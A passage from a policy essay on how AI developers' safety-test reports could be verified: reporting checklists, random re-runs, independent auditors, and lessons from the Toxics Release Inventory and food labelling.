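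#### Published working

The closest equivalent to Oregon's demand for calculations is the STREAM checklist for reporting AI tests related to chemical and biological weapons (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Its items include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs, and it comes with a three-page template.

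In the comparison of three developers' reports, OpenAI's most fully documented test at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. These reports came out before the checklist, so the scores reflect existing reporting habits, not a refusal to comply. Together, the reports at least partially met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each developer could improve a lot by copying the others' reporting practices. But none gave full details of elicitation, and none specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

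Some of the methods and data behind AI test results are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show this material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers share prompts and records of test runs with vetted outsiders who can try to replicate the work. If that is too risky for now, the researchers would announce what they are withholding and why, and release it later.

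McCaslin and colleagues say that their checklist grades how a test is reported, not the test itself. A better reporting template would not have stopped Volkswagen from manipulating emissions tests on its diesel cars, a case they cite as a warning about companies that supply their own evidence of safety.

#### Random re-runs

In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. After an AI test report is published, an outside body could randomly choose a fifth of its results and rerun those tests on the saved model.

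Suppose a report contains 50 results, 5 of them too low, and evaluators re-run 10 at random. Their chance of picking at least one of the 5 is:

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) = 69%

If only one result is too low, the chance of detecting it is 20%. Random checks would therefore be fairly good at catching a developer that habitually understates its results, but would probably miss a single false one. The evaluators should always repeat the few tests that decided whether the model was safe to release, and choose the rest at random.

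No AI law in METR's guide requires random checks. The nearest proposal is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which would let the American government order accredited private firms to examine a developer. ARI describes these examinations as "for-cause", so unlike random checks, they would require grounds for suspicion first.

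Food labels show that random checks can be useful but are easily abandoned. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded from random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling. Cost would be a weaker excuse for not randomly checking AI test results, because there are so few AI developers.

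#### Evaluators the developer doesn't choose

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. METR stresses that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The auditor could therefore confirm that a company carried out and published its risk assessment without finding out whether the score in it was right.

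The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings removes only some of the pressure, because the auditor may want the job again next year. Europe's Code calls for developers to engage independent evaluators for most new frontier models, and at least every six months for their most capable ones, but developers still choose the evaluators. Under ARI's plan, developers would at first choose among accredited firms, but in the final phase the government would assign one firm to each area of risk.

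Some evaluators have set rules for themselves. SecureBio takes money from some companies to cover its costs, refuses it from others, and discloses which companies are in each group. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it promises to say publicly if it had too little access to a model. These are good rules, but a company that dislikes them can hire another evaluator.

Control over publication also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers evaluators who work temporarily inside a developer. In one version, the developer may correct facts and ask for sensitive details to be removed, but the evaluators control the report. In another, the developer may block the findings if it discloses the purpose and dates of the visit. The second version might persuade a reluctant company to let evaluators in, and readers would at least know that the company had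 blocked a report.

By late 2026, developers and researchers had tried standard formats and voluntary outside testing for AI. Preventing companies from choosing their own auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did, was still only a proposal.

### Is disclosure worth having without verification?

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* argues for starting with disclosure. It would require large developers to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and would exempt start-ups. Anthropic already publishes such a plan, so the proposal would burden it less than most alternatives. But people with no such interest also want disclosure first. Transformer argues that without binding rules, transparency is the only workable check on AI companies, because it lets outside experts find flaws in the companies' tests.

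The history of company accounts is a reason to be patient with early AI reporting. The AI Disclosures Project's *One Year Later* (2025) reprints an essay by Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, on the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Those laws required regular financial reports in a standard format but left the details to accountants, who refined the rules over decades. O'Reilly wants AI companies to begin in the same way, by reporting the measures they already use to run their systems. His colleagues admit in a foreword that they "didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to agree on a standard language for such a new technology. Accountants, by contrast, could build on centuries of business bookkeeping.

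*Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham's essay on AI, warns against expecting quick results from disclosure. The essay doesn't mention the TRI, but Graham co-wrote the study of it with Catherine Miller. She thinks disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer, and that the important question is whether the information improves in "scope, accuracy, and use over time". By that standard, the TRI has a mixed record. Its scope grew enormously and many people used it, but its accuracy lagged. AI models may also change too fast for a disclosure system that needs decades to mature.

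Others think disclosure needs verification from the start. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote their report at the request of California's governor, call their approach "trust but verify". Their main evidence that companies may hide what they know is that tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly casting doubt on them, and oil companies did much the same with climate change. The TRI provides a different reason for verification, because many factories that reported wrong figures seem to have believed them. A developer that tests its model badly could also believe its results.

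ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) applies this view to California's law, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* adds that governments shouldn't require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them. I think this goes slightly too far for safety tests. The TRI's early figures were mostly unverified, but they still alerted managers and legislators to pollution that nobody had added up before. Verifiability is a better guide to how much to rely on a figure than to whether to ask for it.

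The most sceptical view is that publishing information may not change conduct, even when the information is true. Fung, Graham and Weil examined 18 transparency policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that disclosure was often ineffective or even counterproductive. As *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* summarises it, their condition for success is that the information changes what its users do, which in turn changes what the companies do. The paper also cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who doubt that most people understand or use the information companies must give them.

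The paper draws on food labels and rules on AI training data to divide these problems into three gaps. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, nobody may enforce the requirement, or accurate information may have no effect. As an example of the third gap, companies listed sesame as an ingredient more often once they had to disclose it, because they were less likely to be punished for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly attach vague warnings to every model, which would protect the company without informing readers.

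The TRI is a better precedent than food labels. A shopper can avoid sesame, but switching to a safer AI model doesn't protect a customer from a pathogen that someone else makes with the dangerous one. A factory's neighbours are in a similar position, since they usually aren't its customers, but they at least know which factory is near them. The possible victims of an AI model are spread across the world and have no particular reason to read its system card, so most of the scrutiny would have to come from regulators and specialists. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which discusses the TRI, similarly found that pollution disclosure works best through legal mechanisms.

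Under Section 313, which established the TRI, a factory only has to report its releases. California's law, by contrast, requires a large AI developer to follow its own published safety framework or face a fine. If the framework promises stronger safeguards above a certain test score, the company is legally required to adopt them when a model scores that high. But the developer runs the test and writes the framework, which it can change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
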